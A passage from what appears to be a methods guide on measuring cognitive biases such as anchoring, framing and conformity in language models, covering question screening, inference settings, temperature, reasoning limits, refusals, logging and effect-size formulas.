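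On the new version with the name, gpt-oss-120b conformed 39.2% of the time, almost exactly the human rate. The other three conditions make it very hard to defend the claim that the model conforms as people do, but a researcher who had run only this one might have made that claim.

Changing the anchoring questions altered more than the model's familiarity with the experiment. The model knew the answers to the textbook questions, but the new ones were about invented quantities that nobody could know. The rise from 0 to about 1 therefore doesn't show how much memory of the experiment mattered. A better test would replace each known fact with another that the model knows equally well but that no published anchoring study has used.

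In the framing scenario, the model chooses between a sure option and a gamble, with the outcomes described as either gains or losses. When the instructions didn't name the experiment, the model almost always took the sure option under both descriptions. When they did name it, the model took the sure option in the textbook version 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% of the time for losses.

The near-zero effect without the name could mean that the model resists framing, or that the sure option was so attractive that no description could change the choice. Another of Bose's conditions helps separate these explanations, because the model chose the sure option only about half the time when the prompt described it as sceptical and independent-minded, which left plenty of room for a shift. The framing effect on the unnamed textbook version was still only 0.037. On the new version it was −0.144,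 in the opposite direction to the human effect.

Sunk cost bias is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Bose found no effect larger than 0.019 under any combination of content, name and personality. But the scenarios included explicit statements that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. These statements ensure that continuing is an error, as the test requires, but they also make the error easy to avoid. Scenarios in which stopping is only slightly better would be a harder test.

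All of these results except conformity come from one model at one temperature. For some effects, including framing, the new and textbook versions also used only one scenario each, so the larger framing effect on new content might be due to the scenario chosen. A fifth experiment, on favouritism between groups, was hard to score because the model often refused to take part.

### Four explanations for one result

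If a model follows the group after the prompt names Asch's experiment, it may be reproducing a memorised result or treating the label as an instruction. It may also have detected the test and be answering as a participant would be expected to, or it may have a standing tendency to follow groups. The table gives a comparison for each pair of explanations. The first and fifth comparisons follow Bose's design, and the fourth adapts a test that Bose proposes but has not run.

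| Explanations | Comparison | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised result or standing tendency | Textbook version and new version, both unnamed | Memory predicts a weaker effect on the new version; a tendency predicts a similar one |
| Memorised result or following the label | A new task labelled as a made-up effect, "in which people pick the leftmost line" | Memory predicts no change; following the label predicts more leftmost choices |
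| Memorised result or awareness of a test | A new task with and without the notice "This is a psychology experiment" | Memory predicts no change; awareness predicts one |
| Following the label or awareness of a test | A conformity task wrongly labelled as a study of sunk cost | Following the label predicts no conformity; awareness predicts that conformity remains |
| Following the label or standing tendency | The same task, named and unnamed | Following the label predicts an effect only with the name; a tendency predicts it in both |
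| Awareness of a test or standing tendency | The same group pressure in an ordinary work task and in an announced experiment | Awareness predicts an effect only in the experiment; a tendency predicts it in both |

Bose asks whether mislabelling a conformity task as a study of anchoring would produce anchoring. This would be hard to tell if the group's answer is a number, because moving towards it could count as either anchoring or conformity. Sunk cost is a better wrong label because the task involves no earlier investment. The prediction for awareness assumes that the model recognises a conformity test from its structure. If it doesn't, a wrong label could remove the effect under both explanations.

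gpt-oss-120b didn't conform without the name, which is evidence against a standing tendency to conform, at least on such easy judgements. Exact recall of the human result is also a poor explanation, since the model's 83.3% rate is more than twice the published one. The model could still have learned only that people conform, and exaggerated it. Bose's data can't distinguish this from following the label or from awareness of a test, because the name could prompt any of the three.

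Memory is a more convincing explanation for one result from Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of trials with new content. Under the same instructions, gpt-oss-120b's rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. Bose reads the smaller fall as a sign of a more general mechanism. But without the cooperative description, gpt-oss-120b's rate fell from 83.3% to 39.2%, so how much the rate falls with new content depends on the rest of the prompt.

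The framing results were different, because naming the experiment had a larger effect on the new scenario than on the textbook one. If the model were recalling the textbook figures, we would expect the opposite. It may instead have learned that framing experiments generally show a difference between gains and losses, and new wording can't remove that kind of memory.

A model that recognises a trick question may also answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use, which can hide a bias. It may recognise the trick even when the question leaves out the experiment's name, because five strangers who all give the same absurd answer are suspicious in any setting. Benchmark designers should therefore include some items that look like ordinary work, such as a report in which several colleagues have recorded the same wrong measurement.

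### Screening the questions

Before running a benchmark, designers usually discard unsuitable questions. Jhang started with 60 questions from the semantic part of SynAnchors and kept 36. Of the 24 discarded, 19 had no factual answer, for example because they asked about preferences or bargaining, three were ambiguous, and two had clearly doubtful answers. Jhang then wrote 24 new questions with verifiable answers and set aside ten of the resulting 60 for a trial run.

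In the trial run, each model answered the ten questions without an anchor in both answer formats, giving 20 estimates per model. Jhang used these to check how often each model could already give the correct answer. Jhang dropped the anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol, which was correct 80% of the time, and for both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were correct 80% and 85% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was correct 70% of the time, and Jhang kept two of its four anchoring tests. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B were correct only 40% and 15% of the time.

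Checking whether models know the answers matters because this knowledge can change their average anchoring index. Suppose two models both have an index of 0.5 on questions they don't know and 0 on questions they do. If the first model knows 80% of the answers, its average index is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the second knows 15%, its average is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. The second looks about four times as biased, although both respond to anchors in the same way when they don't know the answer.

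Another of Jhang's checks removed a whole experiment on base rates, which people often neglect when they interpret evidence. For example, a test might detect 90% of cases of a disease that 1% of people have, but also give a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is then 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8.3%, but people often guess far higher.

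All six model configurations answered all 48 direct trial questions of this kind to within one percentage point. Because there were no errors to explain, Jhang dropped the planned tests of base-rate neglect for every model. These perfect scores depended on how the questions presented the numbers. When Jhang later wrote the evidence into prose stories, Qwen3-8B's single-number answers on the percentage scale were wrong by 37 percentage points on average. The stories and the way of running the model also differed, so wording may not explain the whole change. Still, a perfect score on one form of a problem is a reason to try a harder form before concluding that the bias is absent.

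Screening out facts that a model reliably recalls also limits the average index to questions on which the model is uncertain. That is useful for studying susceptibility, but a company whose staff mostly ask about facts the model recalls would see a smaller effect. A benchmark can serve both purposes by reporting the index on uncertain questions and the share of all questions that were uncertain.

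Researchers can also screen questions in the opposite way. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 adopted anchors, with either restricted or full verification of its answers. One planned analysis used all 53 questions. Another removed the 27 that the model had always got wrong under restricted verification without an anchor. No question met this criterion under full verification, so one comparison was between 26 questions under restricted verification and all 53 under full verification.

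Such a comparison can show a difference where none exists. Suppose a model adopts the anchor on 60% of trials with the 27 hard questions and 10% with the other 26, whatever the level of verification. The restricted condition, which keeps only those 26, would show a rate of 10%, while the full condition would show (27 × 60% + 26 × 10%) / 53, or about 35%. Using the same questions in both conditions removes the problem. *The Civilization Framework* also reports the analysis with all 53 questions.

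When a designer screens questions separately for each model, every model answers a different set, which makes the results hard to compare. The designer can report each model's results on its own uncertain questions and also on the questions that all the models were uncertain about. This shared set may be small and unusual, especially if the comparison includes both strong and weak models.

Designers should also use separate sets of replies for screening questions and for the final analysis. Suppose a model's unanchored estimates for the length of a river average 170 km, but one reply is 120 km. A designer who keeps questions with low unanchored estimates might select the river question because of that reply. If the same reply then serves as the control, an anchored estimate of 170 km looks like a rise of 50 km, even though it equals the model's unanchored average.

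### Templates and independent scenarios

*CoBRA* (2025), a toolkit for controlling biases in simulated people, builds its templates from historically important experiments that other researchers have replicated and that can be turned into prompts with blanks to fill. These experiments include Milgram's obedience experiment and Wason's card-selection task. The criteria favour well-established effects, but also the experiments most likely to be in a model's training data. An experiment's structure remains recognisable even when the blanks are filled with new names and numbers.

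Prompts from one template also share its peculiarities. If a story about a phone purchase happens to make one option unattractive, a thousand versions with different prices may all have the same flaw. The number of independent scenarios therefore matters more than the number of prompts. For *k* scenarios with *m* replies each, the uncertainty of the average effect is:

standard error = √(*s*²/*k* + *r*²/(*k* × *m*))

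Here *s* is the SD of the true effect between scenarios, and *r* is the SD of an effect measured from single replies within one scenario. More replies reduce only the second term. The table gives results for 160 measurements, assuming both SDs are 0.3 on the anchoring index scale.

| Scenarios | Replies per scenario | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | ±0.59 |
| 8 | 20 | ±0.21 |
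| 40 | 4 | ±0.10 |
| 160 | 1 | ±0.07 |

Bose collected about 160 answers in each framing condition, so the results are precise for the scenarios tested. But Bose used one scenario for each type of content, so the results give little evidence of how much framing effects vary between scenarios.

A benchmark needs more scenarios when the measured effect varies more between them or when the effect it should detect is smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, it needs roughly (2.8 × SD / effect)² scenarios, where SD is the standard deviation of the measured effect across scenarios. In Jhang's 50 questions with random anchors, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an average index of 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.069 to 0.098. That implies an SD of about 0.3, so detecting an average index of 0.10 would take about 71 questions.

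For gpt-oss-120b, the interval was far wider, from −0.94 to 0.98. The implied SD is about 3.5, and the same formula puts the number of questions needed at more than 9,000. The index of 0.946 for Qwen3-8B is also much less certain than it looks, since its interval ran from −0.23 to 2.23 and included zero.

A few extreme answers can produce intervals this wide. Jhang's high anchor was 2.25 times the low one. If a model's two estimates for a question differ by a factor of 1,000, the index for that question is ln(1,000)/ln(2.25), or about 8.5, which alone adds 0.17 to an average over 50 questions. Repeating each prompt would show whether such an answer recurs. Questions with a narrower range of plausible answers would also help, although they may leave less room for anchoring.

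Jhang used trial data to estimate which tests had enough questions, by repeatedly drawing scenarios at random, each with all its answers. Jhang dropped 13 planned tests for gpt-oss-120b because they were unlikely to detect the effects of interest. In the experiment on defaults, two tests for Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 39 and 36 questions, but Jhang had only 32 and dropped the tests instead of adding more.

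Templates are still useful for varying numbers, names and the order of options within a scenario, but to add an independent scenario, the designer has to change the situation and the knowledge it requires. Four separately worded questions about a river, a price, a population and the duration of a voyage provide more variety than one question repeated with ten different rivers. The analysis should count each template as one scenario, however many prompts it generates.

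## Fixing the inference settings and recording the answers

The designer has to choose the inference settings, which include the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), the temperature, the amount of reasoning allowed, the answer format and the maximum reply length. Any of these can change the answers, so if one changes along with the cue, the designer can't tell which of the two affected the estimate.

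### Identical and comparable settings

Within one model, all conditions of an item should run under identical settings and on the same date, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. Jhang had to run Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting in two batches, the second starting on 5 November 2026. The batches contained different items, so a difference between them could come from the items, the date or a change in the service, and Jhang draws no causal conclusion from it. The split did less damage because Jhang had shuffled the items and then the versions within each item, so the versions of an item mostly ran close together. One item had seven of its main calls in the first batch and three in the second.

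A benchmark can use the same prompts, answer format, number of repeats and rules for reading the replies for every model. Other settings may not be comparable even when they look the same. A temperature of 0.7 rescales each model's own probabilities, so one model's answers may vary widely while another's stay nearly constant. Jhang ran GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b at settings all called "medium", but medium may not mean the same amount of reasoning in each.

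Providers also hide some settings. Jhang reached some models through two command-line programs and could not fully see the provider's system prompt, sampling controls or random seeds. Within those limits, Jhang added no further system prompt, excluded tools and web search, and started a fresh call for every prompt. In a later stage, requests for gpt-oss-120b switched automatically from one hosting company to another when the first was overloaded. The logs didn't record which company had answered, so Jhang treats the results as coming from a mixture of the two services.

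When a provider hides a setting, the designer should record it as unknown instead of assuming a default. The comparison between high and low anchors is still sound if the hidden setting stayed the same throughout, and shuffling the order of the prompts makes a change partway through less likely to favour one condition. A comparison between two models is weaker because it also reflects everything their providers added. When a provider forbids a setting, such as temperature 0, the designer can run every model at a value they all allow, then repeat the test at temperature 0 on the models that allow it, as a check.

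### What temperature does to the effect

Temperature 0 makes results easy to repeat, although hosted models can still vary slightly because of rounding differences in the hardware. But it shows only the most probable answer. The table shows what this can hide for a model that answers either 170 km or 200 km when asked the length of each of two invented rivers. The percentages are the probability of answering 200 km at temperature 1. For other temperatures *T*, we raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to add up to 1.

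| River | Without the anchor | With the anchor | Effect at temperature 1 | Effect at 0.5 | Effect at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 40% | 9.0 km | 8.9 km | 0 km |
| Second | 45% | 55% | 3.0 km | 5.9 km | 30 km |

The anchor shifts more probability for the first river than for the second, but at temperature 0 the model answers 170 km both times, so the effect disappears. For the second river, a small shift changes which answer is most likely, and the model's answer jumps by the full 30 km. The calculation is exact only when the answer is a single token, but longer answers can show the same problem.

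A benchmark that uses only temperature 0 measures how often and how far the top answer changes. This is the right measure for a company that runs its model at temperature 0. For other uses, the designer should sample at a higher temperature and repeat each prompt. In *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wadi and Fredette (2025) argue that a single sample is not enough to evaluate a model because it does not show how much the answers vary.

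*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that some tasks work best with nearly deterministic answers and others with more varied ones, yet most applications use a single temperature. Bias studies often choose a temperature without testing others. Bose used 0.7 throughout, but calls the choice ad hoc and lists it as a limitation. Infobip's study of model judges did better by running every condition at four temperatures. Within individual temperatures, the full metadata still generally lowered scores more than the revision note alone.

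### Twenty identical answers

Repeated runs can look more informative than they are. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) tested five models by asking them to set the launch price of a new smartwatch after a low or a high number, with 20 runs per model in each condition. The anchoring index was 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar each gave the same price in all 40 of its runs, so their standard deviation was 0 and the anchor made no difference.

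The meaning of the identical answers depends on how the models were run. At temperature 0, the other 19 runs in a condition would just have repeated the first. If each run was an independent sample, 20 identical answers show that other answers were uncommon but don't rule them out. A model that gives some other price 14% of the time would still give its usual price 20 times in a row in about 5% of such tests.

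Suppose the high anchor lowered the probability of a model's usual price from 99.9% to 97% by making a higher price more likely. All 20 answers would still be the same in 54% of experiments, since 0.97²⁰ is about 0.54. A *t*-test, which compares a difference with the spread of the data, can't detect the shift when both are 0. More runs might reveal it, but only for this smartwatch.

Answers varied more in Cohen and Hage-Youssef's study. They first asked each model 1,000 times to recommend a price for a T-shirt, without suggesting one. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended $63.71 on average, with an SD of $4.72, and GPT-5.4 Mini recommended $56.97, with an SD of $5.35. They then ran each combination of suggested price and source 300 times. If the spread stays the same, the 95% margin of error for a change in Claude's average price is about ±$0.61. With 20 runs in each of the two conditions, it would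 be about ±$2.90.

### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

Users can often limit a model's reasoning to a set number of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. Psychologists often attribute biases in people to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. If reasoning works the same way in language models, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan tested this prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* in October 2026.

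Kraishan took 30 management scenarios from the battery by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, and fixed the selection before running any model. Each scenario had a control and a biased version, and the model answered by choosing a numbered option on a 7-point or 11-point scale. Kraishan tested seven models from four families, comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one in each family. For GPT-5.1, this meant running the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

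The reasoning models ran with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. Kraishan ran every prompt ten times at temperature 1, for 12,350 calls in total, and recorded how many reasoning tokens each call used. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
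| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The same limits on reasoning tokens affected the models differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within every limit but used far fewer tokens than the larger ones allowed. All calls went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Its documentation says that OpenAI's models accept only an effort level, so OpenRouter converts the limit into one. GPT-5.1 produced practically the same amount of reasoning under all three positive limits. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not follow the limits. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it.

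A study that reported only the requested limits would have plotted GPT-5.1's bias at three different levels of reasoning when the level was actually the same, and would have wrongly listed DeepSeek-R1 at 0 tokens as answering without reasoning. Kraishan excluded the runs at limit 0 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 (1,300 of the 12,350 calls, going by the study's design) and used non-reasoning models from the same families to represent zero reasoning.

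The main result was that reasoning didn't reduce bias. Kraishan's score runs from −1 to 1, with positive values for shifts in the direction found in people. Its absolute value measures how sensitive the model is to the biasing feature. The average absolute value was slightly higher with reasoning in all four model families. For GPT-5.1, it was 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without. Across the families, the difference was 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so the data don't establish that reasoning makes bias worse. Within each model, bias didn't reliably fall as the number of reasoning tokens rose.

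Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, with an average score of 0.163, and it was positive in all seven models. Framing was reliably reversed, with an average of −0.336. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (continuing with a failing course of action) also had negative averages in every model, but each was tested with five scenarios, too few for Kraishan to confirm the reversals statistically. The availability score was close to zero.

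Kraishan also tried adding an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring effect fell in all five anchoring scenarios, but the average fall was only 0.015, or about 9%, and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Kraishan suggests testing the instruction further, though on these figures it would leave most of the anchoring in place.

The evidence about longer reasoning is narrower than the 8,192-token limit suggests. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned substantially longer when the limit was higher, and it never averaged more than about 800 tokens on any scenario. The amount of reasoning varied more for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but mostly for reasons outside Kraishan's control. Kraishan calculated the trend separately for each scenario, which removes the effect of lasting differences in difficulty between scenarios. But unusually long reasoning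 might still be a sign that the model was undecided rather than a cause of its answer.

Other studies have found benefits from reasoning, including the two mentioned earlier by Huang and colleagues and by Takenami and colleagues. According to Kraishan, *The Bias is in the Details* found that two reasoning models resisted framing better, but not the other biases. These studies differ in their models, tasks and scoring, so they don't directly contradict Kraishan's results. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason also mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference between the two. Kraishan's cleanest comparisons, for GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed only whether the model reasoned.

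An equal limit on total length can also cut some models off before they answer. If reasoning and answer had shared 1,200 tokens in this study, GPT-5.1 would have finished easily, but DeepSeek-R1 would often have run out before answering. Kraishan discovered this risk in a trial run, so the main study set aside a fixed number of tokens for the answer on top of the reasoning limit. A designer comparing models can run each at several settings, report the tokens used, and check whether the models' ranking depends on the setting.

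### Asking for the answer in another form

The answer format is also a setting that can change the results. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one number lowered the index for random anchors in Qwen3-8B but raised it in gpt-oss-120b. Jhang combined the five estimates by multiplying each by its weight and adding the products. In one probability question, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which combine to 1.925%.

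A lower index in the five-estimate format may not mean the anchor had less influence on the model. Suppose a model answers 300 km after an anchor of 300 km. When asked for five estimates, it might write 300, 250, 200, 150 and 100 km with equal weights, for an average of 200 km. Its first estimate still copies the anchor, and the average is lower only because the format required four more numbers. Researchers can check for this if they keep the individual estimates.

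Jhang later separated the format's request for weights from the use of those weights in the calculation. Four models answered problems that had exact answers. Some required updating a probability on evidence, and others presented the same facts in positive or negative terms. The table gives the average errors in percentage points, along with the gap between the answers to the positive and negative versions.

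| What the prompt asked for | Error on evidence problems | Error on framing problems | Gap between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic steps, then a number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three figures by about 2.8, 2.1 and 3.9 points. Jhang then took the replies that contained weights and averaged their estimates with and without the weights, which changed the figures by less than 0.1 points. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the request changing the estimates themselves. Testing only different ways of averaging the same replies would have missed this.

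The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. On average, weighted estimates had a framing error 5.76 points lower than single numbers did, mainly because the error for Google's Gemma 4 fell by 31.5 points. Without Gemma, the average error would have risen by 2.82 points.

The response scale also affected the results. In an exploratory stage, Qwen3-8B's error on evidence problems was 32.9 points when it answered on a scale from 0 to 100 and 21.3 on a scale from 0 to 7. This suggested that an unfamiliar scale might stop the model from copying percentages from the prompt. Jhang then ran a preregistered test with four models on scales from 0 to 100, 0 to 13 and 0 to 15. When the prompt gave its evidence in percentages, the share of replies that repeated one of its numbers fell from 31.3% on the largest scale to 0.8% and 1.6% on the smaller ones, but the average error rose by about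 6.8 points on both smaller scales.

When the prompt gave frequencies instead, the share of matches fell from 5.5% to 0%. No match was possible, because the smallest number in these prompts was 22 and the smaller scales stopped at 13 and 15. Errors rose by 8.2 and 11.5 points. A benchmark should therefore use one scale for all conditions, chosen before the main run.

### Sampled answers and answer probabilities

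With some models, a researcher can read the probabilities of the possible answers directly instead of estimating them from samples. Valencia-Clavijo did this with six small open models and questions about percentages. For each prompt, he calculated the probability of every reply from "0%" to "100%", rescaled the 101 probabilities to add up to 1, and took their weighted average as the model's estimate:

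estimate = 0 × *p*₀ + 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + … + 100 × *p*₁₀₀

If a model gave 20% a probability of 0.7 and 40% a probability of 0.3, its probability-weighted estimate would be 26%. If a higher anchor changed the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate would be 28%. Valencia-Clavijo compared anchors of 10 and 65 and found that the higher anchor generally raised the estimate, with a median difference of 7.17 percentage points across the six models.

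This method can detect shifts that 20 identical smartwatch prices might hide, and it has no sampling error. But the 101 probabilities come from one run of the model on one prompt, so they are not 101 independent observations. Valencia-Clavijo therefore treats his significance tests on them as descriptions of the prompts he tested, not as evidence about new ones.

The rescaling can also mislead. If a model normally begins its reply with "I think", the 101 bare percentages might have a combined probability of only 2%. The calculation would then describe a kind of reply that the model rarely gives. For a reasoning model, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning that comes before the answer, so the researcher would still have to sample the reasoning many times. The necessary probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

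*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* uses a narrower set of answers. The researchers turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, and the model had to reply with a letter. Each letter is a single token, so its probability is easy to read. The options were the correct answer, the two anchors and values in between, and the control prompt used the same ones. This keeps the format constant, but the control prompt also shows both anchors, and the model can't choose an answer outside their range. The format is better suited to studying a model's internal components than to estimating how far an anchor would move a free-form answer.

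When probabilities are available, a designer can use them alongside a smaller set of sampled replies. If both show a shift of similar size, the fixed list of answers is probably not distorting the result. If the shifts differ, the sampled replies better reflect what users would see.

### Refusals and missing answers

A benchmark needs a program, called a parser, to extract the answer from each reply. A badly designed parser can create an anchoring effect that the model didn't show. If the model writes "The river is shorter than 300 km, so I'd say 170", a parser that takes the first number records the anchor, 300, as the answer. Kraishan's parser reduced this risk by looking for the requested format first and accepting only numbers that matched one of the options. It extracted an answer from 99.4% of the replies in the analysis.

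The unreadable replies were spread unevenly. Qwen3's non-reasoning version gave a quantity, such as a percentage, instead of an option number in 7.2% of its replies, mostly on the anchoring scenarios. Kraishan excluded these replies. The exclusions affected only about 1% of the scores, but mainly those for anchoring, the bias for which the size of the number matters most.

Unreadable replies can also be the main result. Bose included a version of the minimal-group experiment, in which psychologists sort people into groups on a trivial basis and ask them to share out points. People tend to give more to their own group. The textbook version sorted participants by whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky, and the new version used nonsense group names and a coin flip. Instead of sharing out points, gpt-oss-120b sometimes apologized and said it couldn't comply. The table shows how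 often it refused when the prompt assigned it no personality.

| Version | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook groups | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| New groups | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Naming the experiment made refusals more common with the textbook groups and less common with the new, fictional ones. Bose suggests that the name may have made clear that the task with the fictional groups was harmless. The model refused in at most 4.4% of trials when the prompt described it as cooperative or sceptical.

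Bose's program at first recorded these refusals as parsing failures because it searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, and the model used curly ones. The refusals turned out to be the experiment's main finding, but they looked like formatting errors until Bose corrected the program.

Dropping the refusals would also make the favouritism scores hard to compare between conditions. The score is the points given to the model's own group minus those given to the other group, divided by the total. Suppose the model refuses 23.8% of the trials in one condition and its score averages 0.23 on the rest. If it would have given all the points to its own group in every refused trial, the true average would be 0.762 × 0.23 + 0.238 × 1, or about 0.41. If it would have given them all to the other group, the average would be about −0.06. These extremes are unlikely, but they show how much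 the missing answers could matter. The range would be far narrower in a condition with 2% refusals.

Jhang built this kind of check into the analysis. For answers on a scale from 0 to 100, Jhang replaced each missing one with whichever end of the scale was least favourable to the result. In one test of hindsight bias with Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting, the estimated difference between answer formats was a statistically significant 1.64 percentage points across 89 complete items. Adding one incomplete item with the worst-case replacement reduced the difference to 1.14 points, which was no longer significant. The check doesn't work for the anchoring questions because a length or a price has no upper limit to use as the worst case, so Jhang used only items with complete answers for those.

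Retries need a rule as well. Jhang allowed one retry after an unreadable reply and kept the first valid answer. This is reasonable when failures are accidental, but if a model fails to answer mainly when it treats the anchor as unreliable, a retry that produces a number removes some evidence of its resistance from the data. Logging failed attempts lets researchers check whether they were more common in one condition.

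Excluding a whole model raises the same concern. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested Gemini 3 Flash but left it out of their main analysis. They describe its replies as somewhat unreliable and incoherent, and say it showed little or no systematic response to the suggested price or its source. Incoherent replies can justify an exclusion, but a lack of response can't, because dropping models that show no effect makes the effect look more widespread than it is. They disclose the exclusion, and a designer can avoid ambiguity about the reason for one by setting a minimum rate of valid replies in advance.

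### What to log

Four of gpt-oss-120b's replies in a later stage of Jhang's study stopped in the middle of a calculation. They had probably reached the length limit, but Jhang could not confirm this because the logs didn't include the number of tokens used or the reason each reply ended. Such details cost almost nothing to save during a run and are often impossible to recover afterwards. For every call, a benchmark should log:

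- the model identifier requested and the one returned, the provider, the version of the interface, and the company that actually served the request
- the date and time, and the call's place in the shuffled order
- the item, condition and repeat number
- the complete prompt, including any system prompt, earlier turns and tools
- the temperature, other sampling controls and random seed
- the reasoning setting requested and the reasoning tokens used
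- the length limit, the total tokens used and the reason the reply ended
- the answer format and response scale
- the complete reply, the answer extracted from it and the version of the parser
- the outcome, as a valid answer, refusal, wrong format, cut-off reply or technical failure
- every failed attempt and retry
- any setting that the provider hid, changed or ignored, marked as such

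## Calculating and reporting the size of the effect

Suppose a model's estimates of the length of the 200 km river average 204 km without an anchor, 212 km after a random anchor of 300 km, and 196 km after a random anchor of 133 km. A benchmark could report that the high anchor raised the estimate by 8 km, that the two anchored estimates were 16 km apart, or that the anchoring index was about 0.10. All three are correct, but they serve different purposes, and the choice of measure can change which of two models looks more biased.

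### Shifts and indices

The simplest measure is the raw shift:

raw shift = average answer with the cue − average answer in the control condition

In this example, the raw shift is +8 km for the high anchor and −8 km for the low one. Because the raw shift keeps the original units, a user can judge whether 8 km matters, but a benchmark can't average it over questions about rivers, prices and populations.

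Jacowitz and Kahneman solved this problem in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995) by dividing by the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the river, this gives 16/167, or about 0.096. With a control answer, you can calculate the effect of each anchor separately in the same way. The high anchor pulled the estimate 8 km out of a possible 96 km (0.08), and the low anchor pulled it 8 km out of a possible 71 km (0.11).

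Jhang calculates the index for each item on natural logarithms:

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

For the river, this is 0.0785/0.8134, which is also about 0.10. The two versions agree because the anchors are fairly close together. With anchors of 20 and 2,000 km and estimates of 100 and 400 km, the ordinary index would be 0.15 and the log index 0.30. The log version suits quantities whose errors tend to be proportional, but it works only for positive numbers, which excludes a temperature of −5°C or a company's loss.

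Both versions become unstable when the anchors are very close. A chance difference of 5 km between the two estimates changes the ordinary index by 0.03 if the anchors are 167 km apart, but by 0.5 if they are 10 km apart.

Source selectivity compares two log indices:

source selectivity = log index for plausible anchors − log index for random anchors

Suppose the model answers 240 and 165 km when the prompt attributes the same two anchors to a guidebook. The index for plausible anchors is then 0.46, and the selectivity is 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36. Chance variation in either index affects the difference, so measuring selectivity precisely usually requires more items than measuring one index.

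### Choices on a numbered scale

Many bias tests ask the model to choose a numbered option instead of estimating a quantity. Kraishan scores such tests with this formula:

*s* = *k* × (average option in the test condition − average option in the control condition) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options, so *n* − 1 is the largest possible shift. *k* is +1 if the bias predicts a higher option and −1 if it predicts a lower one, so for every bias a positive score means the model shifted in the same direction as humans.

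If the average choice on an 11-point scale rises from 5.2 to 6.8 and the bias predicts a rise, *s* is 1.6/10 = 0.16. If the bias predicts a fall, *s* is −0.16. The same rise of 1.6 on a 7-point scale gives 1.6/6, or about 0.27.

The possible range of *s* depends on the control answers. If their average is 9.5 on a scale from 1 to 11, the cue can raise it by at most 1.5 points, so *s* can't exceed 0.15 in that direction. A score of 0.12 would then look small but be 80% of the maximum. Reporting the control average next to the score lets readers see this.

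Bose found an extreme case in an experiment on returning favours. A scripted peer made a costly request of the model, in some trials after doing it a favour. The model always agreed when the prompt described it as warm and cooperative, and almost never agreed when the prompt described it as sceptical. The favour made almost no difference to the agreement rate under either prompt, but neither result shows how much a favour affects an undecided model.

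### Dividing by the spread

Cohen's *d* expresses a shift relative to how much the answers vary:

*d* = (average with the cue − average in the control condition) / √[(variance with the cue + variance in the control condition) / 2]

If the SD of the river estimates is 10 km in both conditions, a shift of 8 km gives a *d* of 0.8. If the SD is 40 km, the same shift gives 0.2. Researchers use *d* to compare results measured in different units, but it changes with the spread even when the shift stays the same.

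*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports both measures for its eight models. The table shows how far each judge's scores moved on the 0–5 scale when the prompt included the full record with a random earlier score. The last column gives the change in the share of answers that reached the acceptance threshold.

| Model | Raw shift | 95% interval | Cohen's *d* | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
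|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
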